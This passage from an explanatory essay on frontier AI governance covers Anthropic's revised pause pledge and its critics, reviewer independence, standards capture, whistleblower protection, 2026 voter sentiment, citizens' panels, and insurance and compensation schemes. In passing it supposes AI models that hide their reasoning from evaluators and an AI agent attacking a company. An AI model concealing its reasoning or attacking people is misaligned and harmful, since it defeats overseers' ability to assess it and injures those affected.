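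Requiring agreement helps a great deal when errors are independent. If nobody could go ahead until three of the five developers judged the step safe, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall below 1 per cent. The proposals for shared thresholds would also stop one optimistic developer from deciding for everyone.

The formula assumes that developers avoid any step they consider unsafe. A developer facing competition may take such a step anyway because it expects a rival to do so.

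### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Since 2023 the company had said it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

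Anthropic's new policy promises a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it matches their safety. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to take risks is greatest. Anthropic does promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

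Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also said governments had begun to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

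Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and they expect a weaker reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises.

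But the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. From 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubt that the company would have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also welcome the company's new risk reports, which are due every three to six months and cover some models that only employees use.

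Other critics are harsher. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post, treats the change as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. The post calls for Anthropic to stop building larger models and campaign for a general pause, but argues that stopping because of an old promise would have looked like self-sabotage. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the new version says such policies were always meant to lead to regulation, which now seems very unlikely. Another participant replies that the old policy never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the decision really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

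In the example of five developers, if one promised never to take the dangerous step, the chance that another would take it would still be about 34 per cent, which supports Anthropic's argument. But if the promise also led the other four to check more carefully and halve their error rates, the chance would fall to about 19 per cent. The value of a unilateral pledge therefore depends largely on whether others follow it. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, so Anthropic did have some influence on other developers.

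Under the new policy, Anthropic judges whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. The company that profits from taking the risk therefore also decides whether to expose everyone else to it. Anthropic itself thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

### Who gets heard

Developers pay many of the experts who understand frontier models best. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and says they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. These rules are sensible and stricter than those for the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and it is required to commission a review only when it has heavily redacted a report on a highly capable model.

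Companies also help write the rules. The EU's AI Act leaves many details to technical standards, and Amodio warns in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* that industry could use these standards to present its own priorities as objective requirements. A large company can pay engineers to attend standards meetings for years, while a start-up or patients' group usually can't. Large companies can also afford the resulting paperwork more easily. Their engineers may still be right about what is technically possible, so excluding them would probably make the standards worse.

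Employees are often the first to learn of a danger, but they may lose their salary and shares if they speak out. Anthropic promises to accept anonymous reports, to protect the people who make them from retaliation, and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

Countries without frontier developers have little influence over the companies that create the risk. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, users around the world lost access, and their governments had no say in the decision. Those governments can regulate what companies sell in their own markets, as the EU does, but a small country that demands too much may lose the product. It would still be exposed to an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory.

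People who would lose from delay are also easy to overlook, and they usually don't know that they would lose. They include patients waiting for a medicine that AI might help discover. *Risk within Reason* warns that people who bear a risk but do not share the cost of reducing it are likely to demand too much safety. Companies that pay for safety but do not bear the risk have an incentive to provide too little.

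Future generations cannot vote, sue or consent. They might benefit from faster progress, but a permanent catastrophe could harm them far more than a few years' delay. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations and can advise public bodies but not overrule them.

### What voters said in 2026

In one exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Both figures come from Crowell & Moring, which does not name the pollster.

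The poll's wording makes the result hard to interpret, because voters worried about electricity bills, voters worried about human extinction and voters who wanted more data centres could all have given this answer. The result does not show how much delay people would accept in exchange for safety. Exit polls also leave out everyone who did not vote, including children and people in other countries.

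The ballot measures are clearer, but they concern a local problem. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against data centres in his area. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. People who live near a data centre know that it affects them and whom to blame. Organising people against a small chance of catastrophe is much harder, so Congress may act on data centres before it acts on frontier models.

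### Participation and compensation

A citizens' panel gives ordinary people time to hear evidence before they make recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion much more widely, and the next year about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. This suggests that a panel can handle a bitter dispute about values, but it is weaker evidence for frontier AI, where people also dispute the facts. A panel could tell a regulator how much worse it is to approve an unsafe model than to reject a safe one, but it could not determine whether a model hides its reasoning. The organisers can also influence the result by choosing the witnesses.

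Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed "post-normal science" in the 1990s for decisions in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". They proposed widening peer review beyond specialists, and Amodio wants to apply this to AI. The Nimrod's crews and engineers, for example, might have warned about fuel leaks. For AI, reviewers might include nurses who use a diagnostic system or staff at a company that an AI agent has attacked. But people outside a developer have little experience of its unreleased models, and a few good examples do not show that wider review usually leads to better decisions.

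Governments can also fund their own experts, though a public salary does not guarantee independence. The FDA employed both the statistician who objected to aducanumab and the officials who had helped Biogen prepare its case for the drug. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, but they do not choose their reviewers. AI developers could pay similar fees, though a public agency would struggle to match the salaries they offer.

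Compulsory insurance could partly correct the weakness in liability. For the developer with $10 billion, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year. If the insurer could verify the precaution and halve the premium, the developer would willingly pay $20 million for the precaution. But Shavell shows that insurance can make matters worse if the insurer cannot observe how careful a company is, because the premium would be the same whether or not the company took care, and the company would no longer risk its own assets. Independent evaluators could give insurers some of this information, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and none could pay $1 trillion alone.

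A government could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for a disaster. Shavell objects that this would exclude careful companies that could afford the expected damage but not the worst case. It would also favour the largest developers.

A compensation fund can pay victims even if the company responsible is bankrupt. Owners of American nuclear reactors must buy insurance. If an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers, all the owners must contribute to a shared pool, up to a legal limit. This gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Frontier AI developers could create a similar pool. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund to help pay for retraining and tuition for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

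A compensation fund does little to deter carelessness if every developer pays the same regardless of its safety record. A fund also could not compensate people for a catastrophe that killed them or destroyed the economy, so their protection from those risks depends on what developers and governments do beforehand.
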